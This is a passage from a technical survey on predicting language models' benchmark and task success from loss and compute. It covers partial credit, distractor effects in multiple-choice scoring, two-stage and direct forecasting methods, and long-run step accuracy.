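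Measuring the height of the jump would help predict when the athlete will succeed, but for a new kind of task, nobody may know what to measure. The post argues that people often can't divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before they have solved it. The computer scientist Tianshi Li made the related objection in Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which scores will rise suddenly, or when.

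Recent benchmarks for coding agents often report partial credit as well as full success. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) measures partial repair as the share of tests fixed, among those that the program failed before the agent's changes and should pass afterwards. An agent that fixes seven out of ten scores 0.70, but the task still counts as unsolved. *ProgramBench* (2026), in which models rebuild whole programs, warns that its share of tests passed is useful only for comparing models. A single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and the share does not reliably measure how much of the program works.

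*IDE-Bench* (2026) reports a task on which the two kinds of score were far apart. Three models passed 91.7% of the tests in all five attempts, which is consistent with one failure in twelve, but no attempt passed every test. If each of twelve tests had an independent 1-in-12 chance of failing, an attempt would pass them all 35% of the time, and at least one of five attempts would do so 89% of the time. The models probably failed the same test each time, perhaps because of a formatting detail, so trying again didn't help. A developer might be able to correct that detail quickly by hand, but a score of zero doesn't show this.

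*sudo L7* (2026) applies the all-or-nothing rule only to the most important requirements. To pass, an attempt must meet every criterion labelled "crux" or "critical", but it can fail lesser ones. This is close to scoring only the decisive steps, provided the people who write the criteria identify those steps correctly.

### Choosing a score

For forecasting, partial credit is usually better, because it can show improvement while exact success is still near zero. The parts should correspond to real steps in the work. For long addition, that means counting carrying errors and shifts separately instead of counting wrong digits. It is also worth checking on existing models that partial credit rises before exact success does. A flat partial score doesn't rule out a later rise, as the results of Du and colleagues show. (Predicting a larger model's success on programming tasks from smaller models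 needs further steps, which a later section covers.)

Exact success is the better measure for deciding whether to use a model if a partly right output has no value. If someone will review and repair the output, repair time matters more than either score.

Both purposes need enough attempts to detect low success rates. The table assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success.

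| True success rate | Chance that 100 attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 99 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

A model that scores zero out of 100 could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%. Measuring a low rate accurately takes more attempts than detecting that it is above zero. A standard error of about a tenth of the rate requires roughly 100 successes, which takes about 10,000 attempts if the success rate is 1%.

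When only one answer is acceptable and the model's probabilities are available, the total loss on that answer gives the success rate at temperature 1. This requires no sampling, so it works even if the rate is one in a million.

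## Scoring multiple-choice answers

A multiple-choice answer is usually a single letter, so errors can't compound over it, but accuracy on these questions is still much harder to predict than loss. The loss on the right choice depends only on that choice's probability, while accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong choices, called distractors.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation from a model's loss to its multiple-choice score and measures how much predictability is lost at each step.

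### From log-likelihood to a mark

Researchers often score a base model on these questions without letting it write anything. A program looks up the probability the model gives to each listed choice as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. For one question, the calculation goes through four quantities:

1. the log-likelihood of the right choice, which is minus its loss
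2. the probability of the right choice, e^(−loss), in competition with everything else the model could write
3. the share of the right choice, which is its probability divided by the total probability of all the listed choices
4. the mark, which is 1 if the right choice has the largest share and 0 otherwise

Suppose a question has four choices. A smaller model gives the right choice a probability of 0.30 and one wrong choice 0.25, while a larger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45.

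| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right choice | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the strongest distractor | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Probability of each of the other two distractors | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of text that is not on the list | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the right choice (nats) | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| Share of the right choice | 46% | 42% |
| Mark | right | wrong |

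The larger model puts almost all of its probability on the four choices, but two thirds of the probability that moved onto them went to the distractor. It now gets the question wrong, even though its loss on the right choice is clearly lower than the smaller model's.

If the correct choice has more than 50% of the probability, the model's answer is always marked right. Below that, the mark depends on how the rest is split among the distractors. A correct choice with 42% wins if the three distractors have about 19% each, but loses if one of them has 47%.

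When the choices are whole phrases, longer ones tend to have lower probabilities, so many tests adjust for length. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a common adjustment that divides each choice's log-likelihood by its number of characters. If a 4-character choice has a log-likelihood of −4 and a 20-character choice has −10, the short one is far more probable, but the long one scores higher per character (−0.5 versus −1). The adjustment can therefore change whether the same model is marked right or wrong.

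### What the 2024 study measured

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the rank correlation between each score and the computation used in training, across the 6 to 13 models or saved checkpoints in a family. A correlation of 1 means that more computation always went with a better score, and 0 means there was no trend.

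On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the correlation for log-likelihood was above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. Converting log-likelihood to probability didn't change this, because it keeps the models in the same order. That share fell to about 40% after the comparison with the distractors, and it was lower still for accuracy. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks, and the scores had the same order, from most to least predictable, in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

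Part of the last drop comes from using correlations. Suppose the smallest of eight models gets a question wrong and the other seven get it right. The mark never falls as size increases, yet its correlation with size is only 0.58, because a mark with two possible values can't rise steadily. The drop from 90% to 40% doesn't have this problem, since a share can take any value from 0 to 1.

The high correlation for log-likelihood may also be less impressive than it looks. A model trained on more scientific text will probably assign a higher likelihood to every scientific phrase on the list, including the wrong ones. The likelihood of the right choice would then rise reliably whether or not the model could tell it from the others.

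### Why the Brier score does not repair this

One might hope that a gradual score would help, as token edit distance did for arithmetic. The usual candidate is the Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the shares:

Brier score = (1 − share of the right choice)² + sum of (share of each distractor)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the example above, the score worsens from 0.45 to 0.57, so it changes less abruptly than the mark. But it still depends on the distractors. If the larger model had given each of them 0.05, the loss on the right choice would still be 0.92 nats, but the Brier score would be 0.10 instead of 0.57. Predicting the loss perfectly would therefore not be enough to predict the Brier score.

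Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score tracked compute about as poorly as the share did, though better than accuracy did. Because the Brier score is smooth, it doesn't jump when a distractor overtakes the right choice, but the information about that distractor is still missing.

The Brier score, where lower is better, can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the answers. A model that picks one of four choices at random and assigns it 100% probability scores 1.5 on average. If it spreads its probability evenly instead, it scores 0.75, but its answers are still guesses. This may be why Du and colleagues saw Brier scores on MMLU and C-Eval begin to improve before the loss reached their threshold of 2.2, while accuracy stayed at chance.

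### Why the shifts do not average out

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that rises and falls in the probability of distractors don't cancel out over a benchmark's hundreds or thousands of questions, because the mark on each question is not proportional to the shift in probability. If a distractor is just behind the right choice, a small shift toward it changes the mark, but the same shift between two weak distractors does not.

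Suppose the right choice has a probability of 0.40 on every question, and the strongest distractor averages 0.35. If the distractor has exactly 0.35 each time, accuracy is 100%. If it has 0.25 on half the questions and 0.45 on the rest, the average is the same but accuracy is 50%. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires knowing how the distractor's probability varies from question to question, not just its average.

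Accuracy on a whole benchmark can still change smoothly. If the spread of distractor probabilities changes gradually as models grow, so does the number of questions the model answers correctly, even though nobody can say which ones. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that averages over many benchmarks follow clearer trends than single tasks do. Forecasts that predict loss from computation, and then accuracy from loss, depend on such regularity.

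This regularity is not dependable, though. According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), results on individual tasks often go up and down, show no trend or jump suddenly, and a predictable trend in one experimental setup may not appear in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) confirms the finding of Du and colleagues that loss predicts ability for models trained on the same text, even when their architectures differ. But the relationship between loss and ability differs greatly between tasks, and ability doesn't always improve as loss falls.

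### Forecasting each distractor

Schaeffer and colleagues propose forecasting the probabilities of the distractors as well. For each question, a researcher would fit one curve for the right choice and one for every distractor, extend the curves to larger models, and see which is highest. Suppose the larger model in the example used ten times the computation of the smaller one, and both probabilities rise linearly with the logarithm of computation. The lines cross at a probability of 0.35, at about 3.2 times the smaller model's computation, so the researcher would forecast that the model starts to fail the question at that point.

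Such curves might exist, because the probabilities of right and wrong choices tended to rise together as computation increased. But for a given probability of the right choice, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with four choices each would need 4,000 curves, each fitted to perhaps eight models, and where two curves were close, a small error in either could switch the predicted answer between right and wrong. The study left open whether anyone could extend the curves accurately.

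Some later results suggest that distractors are regular enough to be worth modelling. *ADAGE* (2026) tested models on questions about proverbs, each with three distractors. More than half of the models that answered wrongly picked the most popular distractor, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random. This held even in Amharic, where accuracy was close to guessing. People can also recognize strong distractors in advance. For *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, human question writers marked the wrong answers they considered partly valid. Under likelihood scoring, those answers scored higher than the right one about two thirds of the time.

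The closest follow-up to the proposal is by Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*. They fitted a curve for every choice on 31,554 questions, using the answers of 189 models. The core of their method comes from a 1972 model of human test-takers. Each language model has an ability θ, and each choice k has a slope a and a starting level c:

P(choice k) = e^(aₖθ + cₖ) / sum of e^(aⱼθ + cⱼ) over all choices j

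As ability rises from a low level, models may choose a wrong answer more often if it attracts those with partial knowledge, then less often as they shift to the right one. Fei and colleagues give the example of a science question where models of middling ability tend to choose "Saturn" instead of the right answer, "the Sun". They also added terms for a model's typical confidence, its preference for certain positions on the list, and how it guesses when a question is too hard.

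They then hid some of the answers and predicted them from the rest. Their method correctly predicted the chosen option 70.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the best method that used only right and wrong marks. The gain in predicting whether an answer was right was smaller, from 82.3% to 84.0%.

So curves for distractors carry information, but the method estimates a model's ability from its answers to other questions, which aren't available for a model that doesn't exist yet. Forecasting that model's scores would require a second curve relating computation to ability, which the study doesn't provide. The core formula is also more regular than the example in the table. It makes the logarithm of the ratio between any two choices' probabilities linear in ability, so a distractor and the right choice can switch rank at most once.

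### What else improved the forecasts

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text to test which scores of small models best predict which of two collections will produce the better billion-parameter model. For most small models, the likelihood of the right choice, without regard to the distractors, predicted this at least as well as any other score. On several benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, likelihood scores correctly predicted the better collection more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the larger model's computation.

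Surprisingly, the total likelihood of all the choices, right and wrong, worked about as well, presumably because it reflects how much relevant text a model was trained on. Between a tenth of the target computation and the full amount, accuracy and the scores that penalize probable distractors tended to overtake both likelihoods. A plausible explanation is that the smallest models can't yet distinguish right choices from wrong ones, so comparing the choices mostly adds noise. Choosing between two collections is also easier than predicting the accuracy a model will reach.

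Likelihood can even give the wrong direction for an effect. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and measured how much they gained from looking up passages in a document store. Smaller models that had trained on less text gained more when the score was the likelihood of the right answer, but larger and more thoroughly trained models gained more when the score also included the other choices. The Brier score matched accuracy on the direction of these effects on five of six multiple-choice benchmarks, while likelihood matched it on only one. The Brier score takes the distractors into account, which makes it useful here but also hard to forecast.

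*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a power law to the logarithm of accuracy, without using loss or distractors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a separate network to predict accuracy from earlier scores and individual token losses, on the grounds that the average loss is not enough.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) forecasts accuracy on questions where models write out an answer. It gives small models part of a worked solution so that they score above zero, fits one curve to accuracy as a function of model size and the amount of help, and extends the curve to larger models that get no help. On school mathematics, competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the median forecasting error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3. Modelling distractors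 is not the only way to improve forecasts, because this method works without estimating how popular any wrong answer is. It requires a worked solution for each question or a stronger model to provide the hints.

### The same comparison in free writing

A model that writes freely has no list of choices, but greedy decoding still compares candidate tokens at every position, so the numbers in the table above would have the same effect at a decisive token. Suppose the rest of a program is correct, and the model has to choose between two variable names at one position. The probability of the right name rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and that of the wrong name rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Sampling at a temperature of 1 then succeeds 40% of the time instead of 30%, but greedy decoding goes from always succeeding to always failing. Only alternatives that spoil the output count as distractors, because a harmless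 synonym wouldn't lower either success rate.

Free writing adds a complication that a list of choices avoids, because the right answer can divide its probability among several wordings. If a model gives "6" and "six" a probability of 0.25 each and "7" a probability of 0.40, it favors the right number overall, but greedy decoding writes "7". (Strong distractors matter for voting among samples too: *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the most frequent wrong answer limits its accuracy.)

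Averaged over a large body of text, a model's ranking of the correct token against the alternatives improves quite predictably with size. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured how often 24 models from four families ranked the actual next token first. The negative logarithm of this rate fell as a power law in model size, and the fit was about as good as for loss. The exponent was below 0.1, so a model that ranks the right token first half the time would do so at most 58% of the time if it were ten times larger. Even when the average improves smoothly, the ranking can still reverse at the one token that decides whether a program runs.

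*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* argues that the rank of the right token reflects performance better than its probability does, because common sampling settings change probabilities but not their order. This holds for greedy decoding but not for sampling, where a right token ranked second is much more likely to be picked if its probability is 0.40 than if it is 0.01.

Sampling also makes forecasting simpler, because the success rate on a problem is then a probability that can change gradually and doesn't depend on the correct answer scoring higher than the alternatives. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used this to predict how often Pythia models would solve school mathematics problems at a temperature of 1. A formula based on the likelihood of reference solutions had nearly the same constants even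 when they fitted it to models trained with about 100,000 times less computation than the target model. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those made directly from training computation.

### Limits of the evidence and current tests

The 2024 study tested base models that had at most 13 billion parameters and are now several years old, and it scored them only by likelihood. It also analyzed whole model families after the fact instead of using small models to predict a larger one's results. The arithmetic of the comparison applies to any model, but the figures of 90% and 40% might be quite different for current models.

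Many current tests don't compare likelihoods. Companies often keep their models' token probabilities private, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranks choices by likelihood only for models with downloadable weights and has the others write an answer. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models for one letter, which a program then read. It set the temperature to 0 and turned off optional reasoning where possible. This is close to comparing likelihoods, since a model at temperature 0 writes its most probable letter.

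A model that reasons before it answers is further from the 2024 setup. The reasoning has usually settled the choice by the time the model writes the letter, and different reasoning could have led to a different letter, so its chance of being right is an average over the reasoning it might have written. A plausible distractor can still lead it to the wrong answer, but the probabilities of the letters before it starts to reason may be a poor guide to how often that happens.

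Strong models also get so many ordinary questions right that there are few cases left where a distractor competes with the correct answer. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) makes the test harder by adding choices. Even with easy distractors, going from 4 to 100 choices raised Gemini 3 Pro's error rate from 0.02% to 1%, and the weaker A.X-4.0's from 2.3% to 4.9%.

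When probabilities are unavailable, testers can still record which wrong letter a model writes. Fei and colleagues estimated models' abilities from their wrong answers alone, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking based on all the data. Recording the letters also shows whether a model's remaining errors are scattered or concentrated on a few distractors that it chooses every time.

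## Forecasting task success from loss

Before paying for a large training run, a developer can train a series of small models and extrapolate from their results. Loss extrapolates well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a very accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Forecasting how often a model will write a working program is harder. A forecaster can extrapolate the success rate directly, or extrapolate the loss on correct answers and convert it to a success rate.

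### Extrapolating the success rate

OpenAI extrapolated the success rate for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests for each. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's sampled programs that pass the tests. OpenAI fitted this formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation:

−(mean of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is the training computation, and α and k are positive constants.

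The logarithm undoes the compounding. When only one answer is acceptable, the negative logarithm of the success rate is the total loss on the answer, which adds up over tokens instead of multiplying. If the loss on every token falls as a power law with the same exponent, the total does too. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, derive the same law with the number of parameters N in place of computation:

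success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

The table shows an invented case in which ten times as many parameters halve the total loss.

| Parameters | −ln(success rate) | Success rate | Chance that 100 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11.51 | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| 100 million | 5.76 | 0.32% | 73% |
| 1 billion | 2.88 | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| 10 billion | 1.44 | 24% | practically 0 |
| 100 billion | 0.72 | 49% | practically 0 |

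The second column halves at every step, even though the success rate seems to rise suddenly at around a billion parameters. Someone who could measure the first three rows accurately could therefore forecast the last.

HumanEval problems have many acceptable programs, so the derivation doesn't strictly apply to them, and OpenAI presents its formula as an approximate pattern in the data. OpenAI recorded its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report plots only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

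OpenAI also restricted the fit to problems that every model in it had solved at least once, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. This excludes problems on which an ability might appear late. Some trends also reverse. On the Hindsight Neglect task, earlier models had got worse with size, but GPT-4 did much better, so extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted the wrong direction.

Even a perfect forecast of the mean logarithm of the pass rate does not determine the average pass rate. When some problems are harder than others, converting the mean logarithm back into a pass rate gives a figure that is too low, as also happens with averaged losses.

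### Measuring rates near zero

Small models often have success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, samples answers to a problem until r of them pass, then divides r by the number of attempts to estimate the success rate. They set r to 1 or 2 and capped the attempts, for example at 100,000. Easy problems take only a few attempts, so most of the computation goes to the hard ones.

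Stopping after so few successes makes the estimate too high on average. If the true rate is 1% and r is 1, the estimates average 4.7%, because an early success gives a very high value. With r at 2, they average 1.9%. The overestimate is proportionally larger for lower rates, which makes improvement with model size look slower than it is. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the bias if r is at least 2 and there is no cap on the number of attempts.

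Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on code mixed with other text. They used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rates of models with 2.4 billion. They tried fitting one curve to a whole test and fitting a separate curve to each problem.

| Test and series | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per problem |
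|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract reports an error of 0.05%, the best of the four results for separate curves, and the others are 2.9%, 1.7% and 19%. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model used only about 2.6 times the training computation of the next largest. For problems too hard to give enough successes, the researchers forecast the loss on the right answer and converted it to a success rate using the relationship they saw on easier problems. They point out that loss can help forecast success in this way but can't replace measuring it.

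*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* gives a better idea of how far ahead such forecasts can reach. Schaeffer and colleagues added a constant to the formula to allow for a limit on success, then backtested it on Pythia models solving school mathematics problems. They forecast the chance of solving a problem within a given number of attempts from training compute. For one attempt or 100, the forecasts became reliable only when the largest model used to fit the formula was trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. For 10,000 attempts, that model needed about a thirtieth of the target's compute.

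The fitted constant for a single attempt was about 2, which implies a success rate of at most e^(−2), or 14%, no matter how much compute is used in training. This limit was fitted to one family of weak models and evidently does not apply to later ones, since GPT-4 scored 92% on the same benchmark. However, GPT-4's training data included some of the benchmark's practice problems, and its prompts included worked examples.

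### When the trend bends

The power law may fail for a task with several steps, even if it holds for each step. Suppose a task requires two steps. For every tenfold increase in model size, the total loss falls by three quarters on the first step but by only a fifth on the second.

| Relative model size | Loss on step 1 (nats) | Loss on step 2 (nats) | Actual task success | Forecast from the first two sizes |
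|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.7% | – |
| 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 17% | – |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 41% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 56% | 79% |

The early gains come mostly from the first step, and once that is nearly reliable, the second limits further gains. Hu and colleagues prove that this slowdown occurs whenever each step follows its own power law and success requires every step. Extrapolating from small models therefore overestimates how often larger ones will succeed. This seems especially likely for long tasks, because they are more likely to contain a step that improves slowly.

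Success can also rise faster than the power law predicts, as it did on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up deliberately odd patterns from examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may have several internal mechanisms for a task, and that a better one takes over as models grow. Their evidence is that a formula with two mechanisms fits the curves better, but this is weak support because the formula also has more adjustable constants.

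### Forecasting in two stages

The other approach is to predict the loss on a task's correct answers from model size or computation, then convert that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The curve is flat for weak models, which are guessing, steep in the middle, and flat again near maximum accuracy.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method for its 405-billion-parameter model. Training each of the small models in the first stage took at most 10²² arithmetic operations, and training the large model took 3,800 times that many. For the second stage, Meta added results from its older Llama 2 models, which reached higher accuracies but had different training data and a different tokenizer. The forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, was only slightly too low, though this is one result on one benchmark.

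Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the approach on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained 16 small models, the "ladder", with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The targets were a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion, and the whole ladder took about 1% of the computation for those two. The first stage fits the Chinchilla formula separately to each benchmark to predict L, the loss on the right answer per byte of text. The second stage is

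accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

where a, b, k and L₀ are constants for the benchmark. For HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short scene, the fitted curve was

accuracy = 0.99 − 0.73/(1 + e^(−12.74(L − 0.77)))

The next table uses this curve to show what happens if the first stage overestimates the loss by 5%.

| True loss | Forecast loss | True accuracy | Forecast accuracy | Error |
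|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.05 | 29.7% | 28.0% | 1.7 points |
| 0.77 | 0.81 | 62.5% | 53.7% | 8.8 points |
| 0.55 | 0.58 | 94.8% | 93.2% | 1.6 points |

The same relative error in forecast loss shifts the accuracy forecast over five times as much in the middle of the curve as at the ends. The forecasts of HellaSwag loss were within 1.2%, so the accuracy forecasts were off by 1.2 and 2.1 points. On ARC Challenge, the ladder overestimated the loss by 7.0% for the smaller target and 9.4% for the larger, and its accuracy forecasts were 10.4 and 11.1 points too low. Across all eight benchmarks, the accuracy forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter one.

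### Choosing the loss in the middle

The loss on the right answer doesn't account for the wrong choices, so Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that compares all the choices. It predicted accuracy better in the second stage, but the complete forecasts were worse on average because this loss varies so little between models. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical knowledge, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a 4.7% error in forecasting this loss became a 19.5% error in forecasting accuracy.

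Loss on ordinary web text had a lower average relative error for the smaller target than loss on right answers (3.1% against 5.2%), but it did worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, the two largest benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend using loss on the task's right answers, since loss on web text may be a poor predictor for tasks from other domains.

They also found that forecasts of accuracy tended to be worse on benchmarks where the loss fluctuated more between the last ten saved copies of a small model, with a correlation of 0.82. A forecaster can check this fluctuation before training the large model.

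The ladder worked less well when the model had to answer with the letter of a listed choice. Small models guess in that format, so their results don't show where the curve will rise. To forecast MMLU scores in this format, the researchers needed copies of the target model saved during training, from the first half for the 7-billion-parameter model and the first quarter for the 13-billion one. Those forecasts were within half a point, but they could only be made after much of the training budget had been spent.

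### One stage or two?

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue for leaving out the loss. After rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, they fit

−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α

This is nearly OpenAI's formula, but it takes the logarithm of the average instead of the average of the logarithms. The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and forecast results at up to 6.7 times the computation of the largest model in the fit. The mean relative error was 1.96%, compared with 6.35% for a two-stage method with an S-shaped curve. The two-stage method often fitted the small models better but predicted the large ones worse, because errors from its first stage carried into the second.

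The 1.96% figure probably leaves out some of the harder tests. Across all 12 benchmarks in the paper's table, the same formula has a mean error of 4.7%, with errors of 9.7% on school mathematics and 13.4% on LBPP, a set of programming problems.

Bhagia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about skipping the loss. When they merged their two stages into one formula, the average error rose above 30 points. The results conflict less than they appear to, because Bhagia and colleagues fitted the merged formula's seven constants to the final results of only 16 models, and their targets used roughly 80 and 200 times the computation of the largest of those. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants and extrapolated a much shorter distance. A simple direct formula seems the better first choice for a short extrapolation. For a long one, the intermediate loss may be worth using, because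 every saved copy of a small model adds a point to the S-shaped curve.

Krajewski and colleagues fit their formula only to models that score at least 5 points above guessing. The fits are unreliable below some level of computation, which depends on the task. When the researchers trained models on web text alone, the formula still worked for general questions, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance.

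Task success is hardest to forecast from models that are still guessing. Wu and Lo split questions into easy, medium and hard groups, extrapolate the easy and hard groups separately, and average the two forecasts. On three benchmarks, this predicted a later jump in performance using only models from before the jump. However, they located the jump by eye using the larger models' results, and a forecaster without those results would not know whether a jump was coming.

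### How often the trends are clean

Lourie, Hu and Cho examined whether loss predicts task performance in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, using results from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. On only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) did performance improve smoothly in a straight line when plotted against a simple function of loss. The relationship was irregular on the other 28.

This is good evidence against assuming that performance on a new task will follow a regular trend. It does not mean that 61% of forecasts fail, because the classification counts S-shaped curves as irregular, and a two-stage forecast can sometimes handle them. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that none of the 46 tasks required the model to write out an answer.

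A trend can look irregular because the models' losses are too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models with a narrow range of loss, but showed one in another group with a wider range. However, CommonsenseQA showed a clean trend in the first group and an irregular one in the second.

Most studies that report accurate forecasts chose favorable conditions. OpenAI left out the hardest problems, Bhagia and colleagues excluded two noisy benchmarks, and Krajewski and colleagues dropped models that scored close to chance. These exclusions are sensible, but a developer who wants to forecast success on one particular task can't always make them.

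### Why equal losses can mean different success

Most of these forecasts compare models from one family, trained in the same way. Models from different companies may have been trained differently. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues that models with almost identical loss can differ substantially in task performance.

Models with the same loss can differ in task success because they were trained on different data. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of questions asked in conversation. The RedPajama models did better at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models did better at a given loss on programming languages. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, which lowers loss on code without helping much with conversation. Loss is a much better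 guide among models trained on the same text, and research described in *Small-Scale Experiments* found that this holds even when their tokenizers differ.

**Tokenizers** differ in how much text they put in each token, so loss per token isn't directly comparable between models with different tokenizers. Llama 2's tokenizer averages 3.17 characters per token on a sample of English, and Llama 3's averages 3.94. Suppose a model with the older tokenizer has a loss of 1.6 nats per token and one with the newer tokenizer has a loss of 1.9. These losses are 0.50 and 0.48 nats per character, so the model with the higher loss per token predicts text better. Measuring loss per character or per byte mostly solves this problem.

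**Later training** can change success without changing the pretraining computation, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out. The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. Ending pretraining with practice problems raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's score on school mathematics by 24%, but made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model's score. Extrapolating from small models with this extra training would therefore misjudge the large one. For GPT-4, training on human feedback left the average score on multiple-choice exam questions about the same. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming rewards success directly, so there is less reason to expect the earlier relationship between loss and success to hold afterwards.

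Two copies of the same model can have different success rates if one gets more **thinking time**. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and a test suite can identify a correct answer, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds. A longer chain of thought can also raise the success rate of a single attempt. The pretraining loss is the same in every case, so a forecast has to specify how many attempts and how many tokens the model may use.

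### From short answers to agents

The 2025 forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues and by Schaeffer and colleagues extend to short programs and worked mathematics solutions. Neither study relates pretraining loss to agents' success on long tasks. Majumdar's theoretical work connects a law for loss with a limit on reliability that shrinks as an output drifts from its target. Using this connection to forecast an agent's success would require measuring the drift on the agent's own task, and the drift depends on how the agent handles its mistakes.

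A developer could instead apply the direct method to whole runs by giving a series of models the same tools, later training and token budget, and extrapolating the negative logarithm of their success rates. This could be expensive, because low success rates take many runs to measure and each run may take hours. Forecasting the length of task a model can complete is less expensive, since the developer can test weak models on shorter tasks.

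Converting a short-task forecast into a long-task one is much riskier. Suppose the forecast accuracy for a single step is 92% and the true accuracy is 96%, an error of about the ladder's average size. If a task has 50 such steps, with independent errors and no recovery, the forecast success rate is 1.5% and the true rate is 13%.

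## Measuring step accuracy over a long run

Raising step accuracy to the power of n assumes that the hundredth step is as reliable as the first. Researchers can check this assumption on tasks simple enough for a program to judge every step. Sinha and colleagues published the best-known such test in September 2025, using the running-total task described earlier.

### The running-sum experiment

The model first receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one word and has to reply with only the new total. Since the dictionary provides all the knowledge the task needs and the words provide the plan, the model only has to execute the plan by looking up each number and adding it to the total.

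The researchers gave 100 such sequences to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant step accuracy of 99% would give a 50% horizon of 69 turns, while a horizon of 15 corresponds to an average step accuracy of 95.5%.

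Larger models lasted longer, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking with size, although three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a law. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of them, even over long runs. When they received each number directly and only had to add it to a running total, accuracy slowly declined. The full task, which combines lookup with the running total, was harder still.

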